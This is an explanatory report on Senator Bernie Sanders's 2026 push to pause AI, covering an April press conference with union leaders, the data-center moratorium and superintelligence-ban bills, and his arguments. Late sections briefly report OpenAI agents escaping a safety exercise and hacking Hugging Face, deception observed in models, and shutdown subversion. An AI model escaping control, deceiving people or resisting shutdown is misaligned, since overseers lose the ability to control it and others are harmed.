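# Bernie Sanders, US Union Leaders and the Call to Pause AI, April 2026

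## What happened in April 2026

On Thursday, 16 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and the leaders of six American labor organizations held a press conference on Capitol Hill about artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs. Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, wanted Congress to stop the construction of new AI data centers until it passed protections for workers and the public. The labor leaders all wanted protections, but only two explicitly wanted a slowdown as well. Some of the press coverage missed this difference.

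Sanders had been making this demand for months. Davidson (2025) reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* that on 16 December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on data centers, probably the first member of Congress to do so. On 25 March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill to impose one. On 12 April, he spoke in New York at the rally that launched Union Now, a fund for workers who organize or strike.

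### Data centers and unions

An AI data center is a building full of computers that companies use to train AI models or to run them for users. To train a model, engineers feed a program huge quantities of text, images or other data, and the computers gradually adjust billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions. Training a leading model uses many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. When someone types a question into a chatbot, computers in a data center run the question through the finished model and send back the answer. One answer takes very little computing compared with training, but demand is constant and grows with the number of users.

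A data-center moratorium is a legal halt to building or upgrading AI data centers until stated conditions are met. Many data centers can both train and run AI models, so a shortage would limit both uses without banning either. A company could still train new models on the computers it already has. A development pause, by contrast, would stop companies from building more capable models at all.

A union is an organization of workers that deals with employers on their behalf, mainly through collective bargaining, the negotiation of a binding contract over pay, hours and working conditions. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) describes how unions and employers now bargain over AI. Unions want advance notice of new systems and a say in how employers use them. They are also likely to seek "work preservation" clauses, which typically require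 management to train existing staff on the new technology or to keep skilled workers on. Employers want flexibility, often through contract language that reserves decisions about technology to management. Even with such language, they have to notify the union and discuss the effects on the workforce, according to the attorney Adam Forman. A contract protects only the workers it covers, and only about a tenth of American workers have a union.

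Unions in the United States mostly organize by trade or industry, and most of the large ones belong to a federation, the AFL-CIO. It has 65 unions and nearly 15 million workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). The AFL-CIO lobbies and coordinates, while its affiliates do the bargaining and set their own policies. Some affiliates contain other unions. For example, the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, AFL-CIO, is a flight attendants' union within the Communications Workers of America, which belongs to the federation (Nelson, *Testimony of Sara Nelson*, 2023). An endorsement by one layer does not commit the others, and they have taken different positions on the moratorium.

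### The weeks before

In March 2026 the Trump administration released a framework for the AI legislation it wanted Congress to pass. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it as limited regulation of AI plus a ban on states passing their own rules. Union leaders objected to that ban and to a provision for speeding up data-center permits. Bloomberg Government noted that the framework included no protection against AI-related discrimination or safety risks at work. The administration did ask for a law against the unauthorized use of AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness, which labor scholars thought could help performers' unions in bargaining. The framework had no legal force. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) therefore overstated it when it wrote after the press conference that the administration had "gone so far as to block states" from setting guardrails, since the administration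 had asked Congress to block them.

Heads of AI companies had been publicly forecasting job losses. Shapero's report for The Hill, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, cited a 2025 warning by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI could eliminate as much as half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected a milder but still disruptive effect. Shapero also cited the view of Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, that AI could replace all white-collar work in 18 months. Sanders gave a slightly weaker version of that forecast in *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, an opinion piece that Fox News ran on the day of the press conference. He wrote that AI could replace most white-collar work in 12 to 18 months.

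The teachers' unions were also unhappy about a robot's appearance at the White House. On 25 March, the day Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, the first lady, Melania Trump, walked into the East Room with a humanoid robot at an international summit on children and education. She suggested that a robot might eventually serve as an educator. The chief executive of the company that makes the robot was proud to have put the first humanoid robot in the White House, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Six weeks later, the AFT's president was still writing about the event, in a Fortune commentary titled *Melania Trump’s robot reveals what this administration really thinks of children* (Weingarten, 2026).

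### The press conference

Sanders spoke first. According to the AFT, whose account names all seven speakers, he opened by calling for a moratorium, arguing that the country should slow the expansion of AI until it has a real plan for workers and communities. Reporters focused mostly on what he said about who would lose and who would gain. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports his warning that, without a "counter reaction," millions of truck, bus and taxi drivers would very likely lose their jobs within a decade. He blamed the richest people on Earth, naming Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison, and said they want to replace human workers. He granted that AI and robotics have "some positive things," but complained that nobody had planned for the rest, and asked how the country could "throw millions of people out on the street" without working out what would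 happen next.

Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous." According to *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*, a Detroit News story carried by the Miami Herald, she wanted workers to fight for protections in their union contracts and Congress to write comprehensive safeguards against sudden job losses to machines or software. Bloomberg Government reported that at a press conference that week she gave the example of the Culinary Workers Union Local 226, which has won terms that require casinos to give workers notice before they introduce new technology.

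Shawn Fain leads the United Auto Workers (UAW), which has roughly 400,000 working members, most in manufacturing and a growing number at universities. He compared the promises about AI with those American workers had heard about NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. He also cited his union's constitution, under which a worker must never become "an adjunct to the tool, rather than its master." If AI made companies richer, he said, the working class should get its fair share, which Axios connected with his long-standing push for a 32-hour week. Development Docket's *Sanders and UAW's Fain Call for AI Moratorium* (2026), a summary of a Detroit Free Press report, adds that he wanted workers to have the right to negotiate over how AI affects their jobs. The same day, Stellantis, the parent company of Chrysler and one of the UAW's main employers, announced a five-year deal with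 Microsoft that included more than 100 AI projects.

Randi Weingarten's AFT had 1.875 million members at its convention in July, according to AFT (2026), including school and college teachers, school support staff, government employees and some nurses. Weingarten asked why unions should be handling AI "contract by contract" when it is a national question. She wanted Congress and the administration to make sure that a human being, "not a robot and not a chatbot," stays in charge of society. But the AFT had received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Wilkins in *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*, an article for the technology site Futurism.

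Becky Pringle was then president of the National Education Association (NEA), the largest teachers' union in the country. The union has 2.8 million members, as Sparks (2026) noted in *NEA’s Outgoing President Reflects on a Turbulent Tenure*, and is not part of the AFL-CIO. Pringle made the news by saying of the first lady's robot that "AI robots cannot replace human teachers." But in a statement the NEA (2026) released the day after the White House event, she said AI could enhance teaching "when used appropriately and safely."

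Sara Nelson's union, the Association of Flight Attendants, was the smallest on the platform. It represented some 55,000 people at 20 airlines when Flanders (2025) interviewed her. Nelson was the bluntest about wanting regulation first: "we're not going to take one step forward until regulation is in place."

Jamie Brown spoke as one of the presidents of National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union, with more than 225,000 members. She said hospital executives were rushing untested AI onto the wards and using it to push unsafe staffing levels, replace nurses' clinical judgment and monitor them at work. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) traces the union's view to fights over hospital software in the early 2000s, well before vendors sold such systems as AI. Brown also called the "unchecked explosion" of data centers a crisis for public health,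 the environment and workers' rights.

### Who asked for a halt

Sanders asked for a federal moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress has enacted safeguards. The labor leaders shared a narrower request, for federal rules and a say for workers in how employers use AI. In June, Bloomberg Law found that, of the leaders at the event, only Brown and Nelson had explicitly supported a slowdown.

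The nurses' union formally endorsed the bill before the press conference. In a fact sheet dated 6 April, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), National Nurses United urges every member of Congress to cosponsor it. The flight attendants' union has not endorsed the bill, though Nelson has publicly supported the idea, telling Bloomberg Law that "we got to slow down and have some regulation in place."

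"We did not call for the moratorium," Weingarten told reporters in May. She said her union, the AFT, wanted protections and safeguards and was deferring to the AFL-CIO on the rest. But the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), an AFT affiliate, formally endorsed the bill and presented itself as joining the nurses.

For now, deferring to the AFL-CIO means not backing a halt. At its convention in June, the federation adopted a resolution on how data centers should be built, with union labor and with technology companies paying their share of energy and water costs. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported from the same convention that Chrissy Lynch, head of the federation's Massachusetts branch, and other leaders there did not support the moratorium. The construction unions, which are a large part of the AFL-CIO, oppose it outright. When a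 questioner raised the split at the National Press Club in April, Shuler called it "a false choice."

Fain's position is the hardest to determine because some coverage treated him as a supporter. Development Docket's headline said he was calling for a moratorium, but its text said only that he had joined a call to regulate AI at work and wanted workers to have the right to negotiate over it. Civic Media (2026) described his joint demand with Sanders as federal safeguards and contract protections, and Fox 2 Detroit's *AI in the auto industry* reported a call for safeguards without mentioning a moratorium. UAW Region 8's *Senator Bernie Sanders Recognizes UAW Member Daughter at Press Conference* (2026) described the bill without endorsing it. The Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat* noted that neither he nor Shuler gave specific policy plans at the UAW convention in June. These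 reports suggest that Fain wants binding rules but has not said whether construction should stop until they exist. The same goes for Pringle, whose reported remarks were about teaching.

### Where the press reports disagree

The most important difference between the accounts is what Sanders wanted to pause. Axios wrote that he wanted a moratorium on AI data centers while policymakers assess their impact. Wilkins, summarizing Axios for Futurism, described a united call by Sanders and labor leaders for "a pause on AI development" until there are ample safety nets (public support such as unemployment pay or retraining) for displaced workers.

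Sanders's staff had used the phrase before Wilkins did. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the press release for the March bill, they called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI." The nurses' fact sheet has nearly the same wording. The professors' association was more exact and wrote of a pause to the development of "AI data centers." In April Sanders asked Congress to stop the construction of data centers, plainly hoping that this would slow the technology.

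Reports also differ on when he told the country's oligarchs to go to hell. Common Dreams (2026) quoted him saying it at the 12 April rally, as a message to "Musk and his friends." The Verge's *Bernie Sanders rallies with labor leaders for AI protections* placed the line at the press conference with the labor leaders, as did the opening of TechRadar's *‘Go to hell’*, but the TechRadar article later attributed it to a written statement accompanying an online video. The Hill, Axios, The Detroit News and the AFT all covered the press conference, and none quoted him saying it there. He therefore said it aloud on 12 April, and the later version looks like a caption for the video.

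Some reports omitted the condition Sanders attached to his forecast about manufacturing jobs. TechRadar quoted him as saying that in ten years "the idea of a manufacturing job will no longer exist." According to the Development Docket summary, he said this would happen without substantial regulation, and The Verge and Civic Media also reported it as a warning about what would happen if nobody acts. TechRadar also reported that he said Musk planned to build 100 million robots a year, but Sanders's own opinion piece that day put the goal at one million.

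In June, The Detroit News reported that Fain had appeared in Washington in April with both Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. But the AFT's list of speakers does not include her, and the April coverage mentions her only as the bill's cosponsor.

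## What the proposed pause would do in law

Sanders's call for a pause has led to two bills. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which he promoted at the 16 April press conference, would halt data center construction. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September, would halt the development of the most advanced AI models. If only the September bill passed, a company could keep building data centers but could not use them to develop such models until a new federal department had written rules.

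Sanders introduced the moratorium bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026. About half of the official text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), consists of findings, which explain why Congress is acting but do not bind anyone. Most are quotations in which executives and scientists predict job losses, surveillance or human extinction, or call for a slowdown. One quotes a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks, but the March bill would not have prohibited it. The bill's binding parts are a section on construction and a section on exports.

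### Which sites the moratorium covers

Under the bill, a site counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests. Press reports often describe the bill as a halt to data centers of more than 20 megawatts, but that figure is only part of one test.

One test, based on use, covers any site whose operator develops or runs AI models there "at scale," however little power the site draws. The bill does not define "at scale," so a court might have to decide how much AI work meets the test.

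The other test concerns equipment and applies whatever the computers are doing, so nobody has to prove what they are running. To meet it, a site must have a capacity or peak load of more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes. It must also have either the wiring to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack (a cabinet that holds a stack of computers) or a cooling system that brings liquid to the hardware. Conventional racks usually draw about 10 kilowatts, while a rack full of AI chips can draw more than 100 and gets too hot for fans alone to cool. The test therefore picks out buildings suited to AI.

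The moratorium could stop a data center smaller than the 20 megawatts cited in headlines from expanding, while allowing a larger one to keep building. Suppose a start-up has a 12-megawatt site where it trains chatbots and answers questions from several million customers. The site is too small to meet the equipment test, but the start-up is developing and running AI models, almost certainly at scale, so the moratorium would stop it from expanding. A bank with a 60-megawatt site for payments, customer records and email could keep building if it did not run AI there at scale and the site lacked the racks and cooling covered by the equipment test, for example because it used fans and its racks drew 8 kilowatts each.

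The equipment test would also cover some sites unrelated to AI. A 25-megawatt supercomputer for weather forecasting would probably qualify, because large scientific machines generally use liquid cooling and the bill has no exemption for science or government. Owners could not avoid the pause by splitting a project into smaller ones. Three 8-megawatt buildings on adjoining lots would count as one 24-megawatt site if the same company, or companies it controlled, owned or operated them.

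### What builders would have to stop

From the day the bill became law, the construction or upgrading of AI data centers could not "commence or proceed." Companies would therefore have to stop work on half-finished buildings, and the bill makes no exception for projects that already have permits.

The bill does not define "upgrading," which matters because AI chips go out of date within a few years. A strict reading would bar companies from replacing the old chips in an existing data center with faster ones. A looser reading would cover only new buildings or a bigger power supply, so the country's AI computing capacity could keep growing in existing buildings. The bill's definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, which favors the strict reading.

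The Secretary of Energy could use subpoenas, written questions and inspections to check compliance, and could make future permits depend on compliance. But the bill sets no fines or prison terms. If a company kept building, the government would probably have to ask a court to stop it.

The Secretary would also publish a quarterly report on every AI data center, covering its financing, water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and benefits, and number of temporary and permanent jobs. Each report would include a certification that the center had used no federal, state or local subsidies. Many existing centers have received state tax breaks and could not honestly certify this, but the bill sets no consequence for them.

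### What must become law before building resumes

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity;
- policies are in place to prevent job displacement due to AI;
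- the American people share in the wealth that the big technology companies generate;
- new or upgraded data centers do not raise consumers' electricity or utility bills;
- they do not worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- the communities they would affect can approve or reject them;
- they receive no government subsidies;
- they create union jobs with strong labor standards, including prevailing wages (the going local rate for each trade), registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which are contracts that set union terms for everyone working on one construction project.

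Some of these conditions are very demanding. The jobs condition requires preventing displacement, which means the loss of a job because a machine or program now does the work. Unemployment pay and retraining help people who have already lost their jobs, so a better safety net would not meet this condition by itself. Wilkins described the April demand as a pause until there were ample safety nets, which was milder than the bill here. The other two conditions allow no increase in electricity bills and no harm to the environment, and hardly any large building could meet the environmental one if a court read it literally. In practice, Congress would decide what the words required when it wrote the later laws.

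Even if Congress passed laws meeting every condition, the moratorium would continue until one of them expressly ended it. For example, Congress might set up a system for approving AI products in 2027, tax AI companies to pay every citizen a dividend in 2028, and deal with everything else on the list in 2029. If none of those laws included a provision ending the moratorium, a developer could not go to court and argue that building could resume because the conditions were met.

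No Congress can bind a later one, so a future majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting its conditions, if the president signed the repeal or enough members voted to override a veto. The bill would, however, change what happens if Congress cannot agree on rules for AI. Construction would stay stopped instead of continuing as it does now, and the companies that wanted to build would have a strong reason to help pass a law.

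Sanders has since proposed one way to meet the condition on wealth. On 18 June he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public half ownership of the country's largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. His proposal would pay Americans $1,000 a year from the government's stake, according to Gioino (2026) in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

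### The ban on chip exports

The moratorium alone would give companies a reason to build abroad, but the bill's last section would make that much harder. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those listed above, if the hardware is meant for AI data centers or for training or running AI at scale elsewhere. The hardware includes chips and anything that contains them, such as computers, networking equipment and storage systems. Because the ban depends on intended use, an American company could still sell laptops to an office in Paris, but it could not sell AI servers to a French data center unless France had comparable laws.

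The ban would also cover shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. Without these provisions, a buyer in a country with comparable laws could pass the hardware on.

Probably no country has such laws now. Even the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules, does not generally require governments to approve AI products before release. The condition also covers jobs, wealth, utility bills and local consent. The export ban would therefore initially cover practically the whole world, including American allies. After Congress ended the moratorium on building at home, exports to countries without comparable laws would remain illegal until Congress also changed the export section.

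Sanders's office presented the ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build a dangerous AI. Two of the executives named in the bill's findings, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had supported a slowdown only if other countries slowed down too. The bill would instead stop American construction immediately and use access to American hardware to press other governments to follow.

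### What the bill leaves alone

Companies could keep training models of any size in the data centers they had finished, and could release more capable models to the public without federal approval. Federal approval of AI products is a condition for lifting the moratorium, so no approval system would exist during the moratorium unless Congress created one separately.

The bill would not restrict employers either. A firm could still replace its staff with AI, and it would not have to give notice, bargain or pay for retraining unless another law or a union contract required it. All the worker protections Sanders talked about in April would come from the later laws. Until then, workers would get only the published figures on wages and jobs at data centers.

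### How the demand changed

Sanders had no bill when he first called for a moratorium. In a post on 16 December 2025, reproduced by the radio station WCBM, he promised to push to stop construction of the data centers behind the "unregulated sprint" in AI. He wanted to "give democracy a chance to catch up" and to spread the benefits beyond the richest 1%. He did not specify in the post what would have to happen before construction resumed.

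The March bill added the conditions and the export ban. By then, according to Sanders's office, more than 100 communities had enacted data-center moratoriums and 12 states were considering statewide ones.

Ocasio-Cortez did not introduce the House version, H.R. 9442, until 24 June. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) had nine cosponsors and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and, presumably because of the export ban, to Foreign Affairs.

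In their March summary, the sponsors wanted to stop companies from releasing products that threatened "the future of humanity." *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, replaces that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability." The new wording is closer to the concerns of the unions than to those of AI-risk campaigners, who mainly fear that humans will lose control of AI.

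On 10 August, Axios published a letter from Sanders to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He told them to "Pause AI development" and "Stop building machines that humans cannot control." Stanciuc (2026), in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, explains that Sanders based the letter on the companies' own published commitments to stop or slow down if their systems became too risky. Sanders warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not.

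Sanders addressed his demand for a development pause to companies, which could have agreed to it without legislation. The week before, OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, so a voluntary delay was possible. But delaying one release is much less than Sanders was asking for. Stanciuc noted that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the government to help build an international system for pacing development, because they thought no company could risk slowing down alone.

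Sanders and Casar announced their own legislation on 3 September but had not yet released the full text. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that act on their own, escaped from a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September, not on 3 September as MeriTalk wrote.

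### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The September bill has a permanent ban and a temporary pause, which apply to different systems. The ban would make it illegal to develop or deploy superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill counts a system as superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if humans still outperformed it at most other things.

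The sponsors had narrowed the first definition since the announcement. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale by then arguably matched people on a broad range of tasks, so the earlier wording might have permanently banned existing products. The new wording requires a system to exceed people at most tasks, which is a much stricter test, but it doesn't specify which tasks to count or which humans to compare the system with.

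The temporary pause would apply to advanced AI, which the sponsors define by a threshold of 10^25 operations used in training, or ten trillion trillion calculations. By common estimates, OpenAI used about twice that to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The pause would therefore apply to new models from all the leading companies, including many less capable than their current ones, but most smaller and specialized systems would fall below the threshold. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

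The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor the most advanced systems. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

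Accounts of the bill differ on how it would treat what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics." These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Roll Call reported that the bill would ban systems that display them. Stan described self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference could be important because researchers have already observed deception in existing models, so a strict ban on systems that can deceive people might apply to much of the industry long before anyone built a superintelligence.

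The penalties are far heavier than anything in the moratorium bill. A person who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. The government could force a company that did so to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." The announcement by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, compared the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, using export controls as one tool.

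| | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Building and upgrading AI data centers; exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws | Superintelligence, permanently; development of models trained with 10^25 or more operations, temporarily |
| What ends the halt | Congress passes laws that meet the conditions and expressly end the moratorium | The new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules; the ban on superintelligence does not end |
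| Terms for workers | Before building resumes: policies to prevent displacement, a share of the wealth, union jobs at data centers | None in the sponsors' September summary |

The two bills also differ in who decides when work can resume. Congress would have to vote to end the moratorium on data centers, but the development pause would end without another vote once the executive branch had set up the department and issued its rules. A president could therefore try to shorten the development pause by issuing weak rules quickly, or prolong it by delaying the department's staffing.

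Passing the September bill would not satisfy the moratorium's conditions. It would create federal approval for advanced systems, but the moratorium bill calls for approval of AI products in general and also sets conditions on jobs, wealth and communities. Congress could meet all the moratorium's conditions without banning superintelligence.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these bills has become law. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists Sanders as the only sponsor of the Senate moratorium bill and shows no action since the day he introduced it, when it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) also shows no action on the House version since its referral to committee.

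The superintelligence bill went to the same Senate committee and had not moved by 2 December, according to Gioino. When Sanders introduced it, Cappelletti (2026) pointed out in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that could not agree on much weaker AI rules.

On 2 December, Sanders gave a Senate speech declaring AI a national emergency. Only the president can formally declare one, so the speech had no legal effect, and no vote followed. He spoke of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs," although the summary of the bill he was promoting included no worker provisions.

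All bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill that month, and the moratorium bill's sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs to keep pursuing it. Democrats won both chambers in November and will decide which bills get votes. Gioino expects Sanders to chair the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, which would let him hold hearings on AI and jobs. But both of his bills went to the Commerce Committee, which he will not control, and most legislation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. President Trump could also veto either bill. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described the pursuit of superintelligence as a race to be won.

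## Sanders's case for a pause

Neither bill is close to becoming law, and Sanders may not have expected the moratorium to pass. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act*, which drew on an interview with him in the spring, called his goals modest: he wanted to start a conversation more than to pass a law. His side of that conversation, in Senate speeches, opinion pieces and the April press conference, comes down to this:

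1. AI and robotics will change the economy more, and much faster, than any earlier technology did, and millions of people may lose their jobs.
2. A few of the richest people in the world are deciding how this happens, and unless someone stops them they will keep most of the gains.
3. Congress has no plan for the people who lose their work.
4. It is wrong to put millions of people out of work without a plan, and wrong for a few owners to make a decision of this size for everyone else.
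5. So the country should stop building AI data centers until it has a plan.

Sanders said in the Senate on 25 February that AI could do "a lot of good things" but had to benefit everyone, including people who don't own it (Congressional Record, 2026). "I am not a Luddite," he told The New Republic, adding that he owned an iPhone and had ridden in a driverless car. He presents the halt as temporary, to allow time for writing rules.

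### Facts and judgments

Sanders's claim about the size and speed of AI's impact is a forecast taken largely from Demis Hassabis, who expects the AI revolution to be ten times bigger and ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution. Sanders multiplies the two and gets 100 times the impact. This is a mistake, because a change ten times as big has ten times the impact however quickly it comes. Only the amount of change per year would be 100 times as great. But the yearly rate is the relevant figure for his complaint that Congress cannot keep up.

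Sanders also cites spending on AI. On 24 March, the day before he introduced the moratorium bill, he told the Senate that four companies were spending almost $700 billion on data centers in 2026. He said this was ten times what the country spent each year on going to the Moon, as a share of the economy (Congressional Record, 2026). The figure shows how much investors expect from AI, which may differ from what AI will do.

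Sanders's staff estimated nearly 100 million job losses in a decade, but his speeches rely more on quotations from Musk, Bill Gates, Suleyman and Amodei. He takes the industry's forecasts seriously while distrusting its motives, which is slightly odd, because an executive who predicts that AI will replace most workers is also telling investors how large the market could be. Sanders allows for this, and when he asked in March whether Musk was exaggerating, he answered, "I don't know."

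Sanders bases his claim that the owners will take the gains on history. *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, the October 2025 report that contains the jobs estimate, was written by his staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. They calculated that since 1973 productivity had risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real wages had fallen by nearly $30 a week. The comparison somewhat overstates how badly workers did, because wages leave out health insurance and other benefits, which have grown. It also doesn't show who will gain from AI, since that depends on taxes, ownership and bargaining power, which Sanders hopes to change.

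His claims about Congress are better supported. In February he said he was not aware of anyone there talking seriously about displaced workers, and on 22 June, according to the Congressional Record (2026), he said Congress had not passed one significant law on the effects of AI. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes, but that law does not help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Sanders thinks a plan for displaced workers would have to cover more than unemployment pay. People without jobs stop paying taxes on their wages, so he has asked how Social Security and Medicare would survive.

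Sanders's case also rests on a moral claim that no forecast could prove. In *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology*, he wrote that in a democracy such decisions "must be made by all Americans." Someone could accept all his predictions and still reply that private companies have always chosen which machines to build, while voters have their say through taxes and regulation. Sanders thinks this change is too large to be handled that way. He says the public agrees with him, and in June he cited a Data for Progress poll in which 63% of Americans supported a national moratorium of at least a year. His bill sets no term, so the poll did not quite measure support for it.

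In June Sanders also argued that the public should own part of the AI industry and help direct it, because companies had trained their models on books, songs, computer code, journalism and social media posts without asking or paying the people who made them. He called this theft. The argument would hold even if AI never eliminated any jobs, but it supports public ownership much better than it supports a pause.

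Sanders has been less clear about what would count as a plan. He gave The New Republic two examples, guaranteed health care and a minimum income. But he also said that work is part of "human fulfillment," so people might lose something important even if the government supported them comfortably. The magazine understood that he was not asking for a policy that prevents all job losses to AI. His bill, however, requires policies to prevent displacement before building can resume.

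### How he joins jobs, power and survival

In April, Sanders published an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal titled *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. In it, he asked six times how the country could "rush forward" with AI. He began with jobs, went on to loneliness, privacy, democracy and the environment, and ended with human extinction.

Sanders argues that the billionaires who will profit when machines replace workers will also gain power over everyone else. He often quotes Larry Ellison's prediction that citizens "will be on their best behavior" because of constant recording. The billionaires' companies are pressing ahead with systems they admit they do not fully understand. Sanders attributes Congress's inaction on these issues to the industry's political spending, which he put in March at more than $150 million and in April at more than $185 million.

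But a remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. An AI system that stayed under control could still take millions of jobs, and sharing the profits from a dangerous system would not make it safer. Some of his remedies also conflict. The public fund he proposed in June would give voters a stake in the growth of companies he wants to restrain. Sanders said the fund's votes would let the public block harmful decisions, but the seven commissioners casting those votes would also be looking after an estimated $7 trillion of public money.

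### From jobs to survival

Sanders first focused on jobs. The title of his office's October 2025 press release, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, reflects that focus. By December, he was writing in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* of "a very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet.

In his March speech, Sanders quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. He also cited a March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 people, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, asked AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Sanders was using a case for pausing AI development to support a halt to data centers.

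Sanders was already worried about human survival when he appeared with the union leaders on 16 April and talked about work. He seems to have chosen his emphasis partly to suit his audience. Two weeks later he brought American and Chinese scientists to the Capitol to discuss the "existential threat" of AI, and on 11 May, in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he called for progress toward a treaty to ban superintelligence.

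Over the summer, Sanders shifted his emphasis away from jobs. In his August letter to three AI chief executives, Sanders (2026) wrote about models escaping their developers' control and about the first use of AI to create new viruses, which he feared could lead to bioweapons. He did not mention jobs. His office also left them out when it announced the superintelligence bill in September. The announcement quoted messages that the escaped OpenAI agents had sent one another and complained that the company had taken nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

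Before his Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders posted that AI threatened "our economy, our society and the future of humanity" (Mullick, 2026, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a national emergency, seeks development ban*). Jobs were still among his concerns, but they were no longer the main one. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) described prepared remarks that focused on human survival and cited warnings from Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Musk and more than 1,000 scientists. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quoted him as "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than humans. Sanders also suggested that recent outages in banking and air travel might be the start of catastrophic breakdowns, though the administration denied that they were major coordinated cyberattacks.

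His reasoning had changed along with his emphasis. In April he argued that people were going to get hurt and nobody had planned for them. In December he granted that the experts' fears might be "misplaced" and that AI might turn out well, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry." This argument requires only a serious chance of catastrophe, so it can hold even if the forecasts are quite uncertain.

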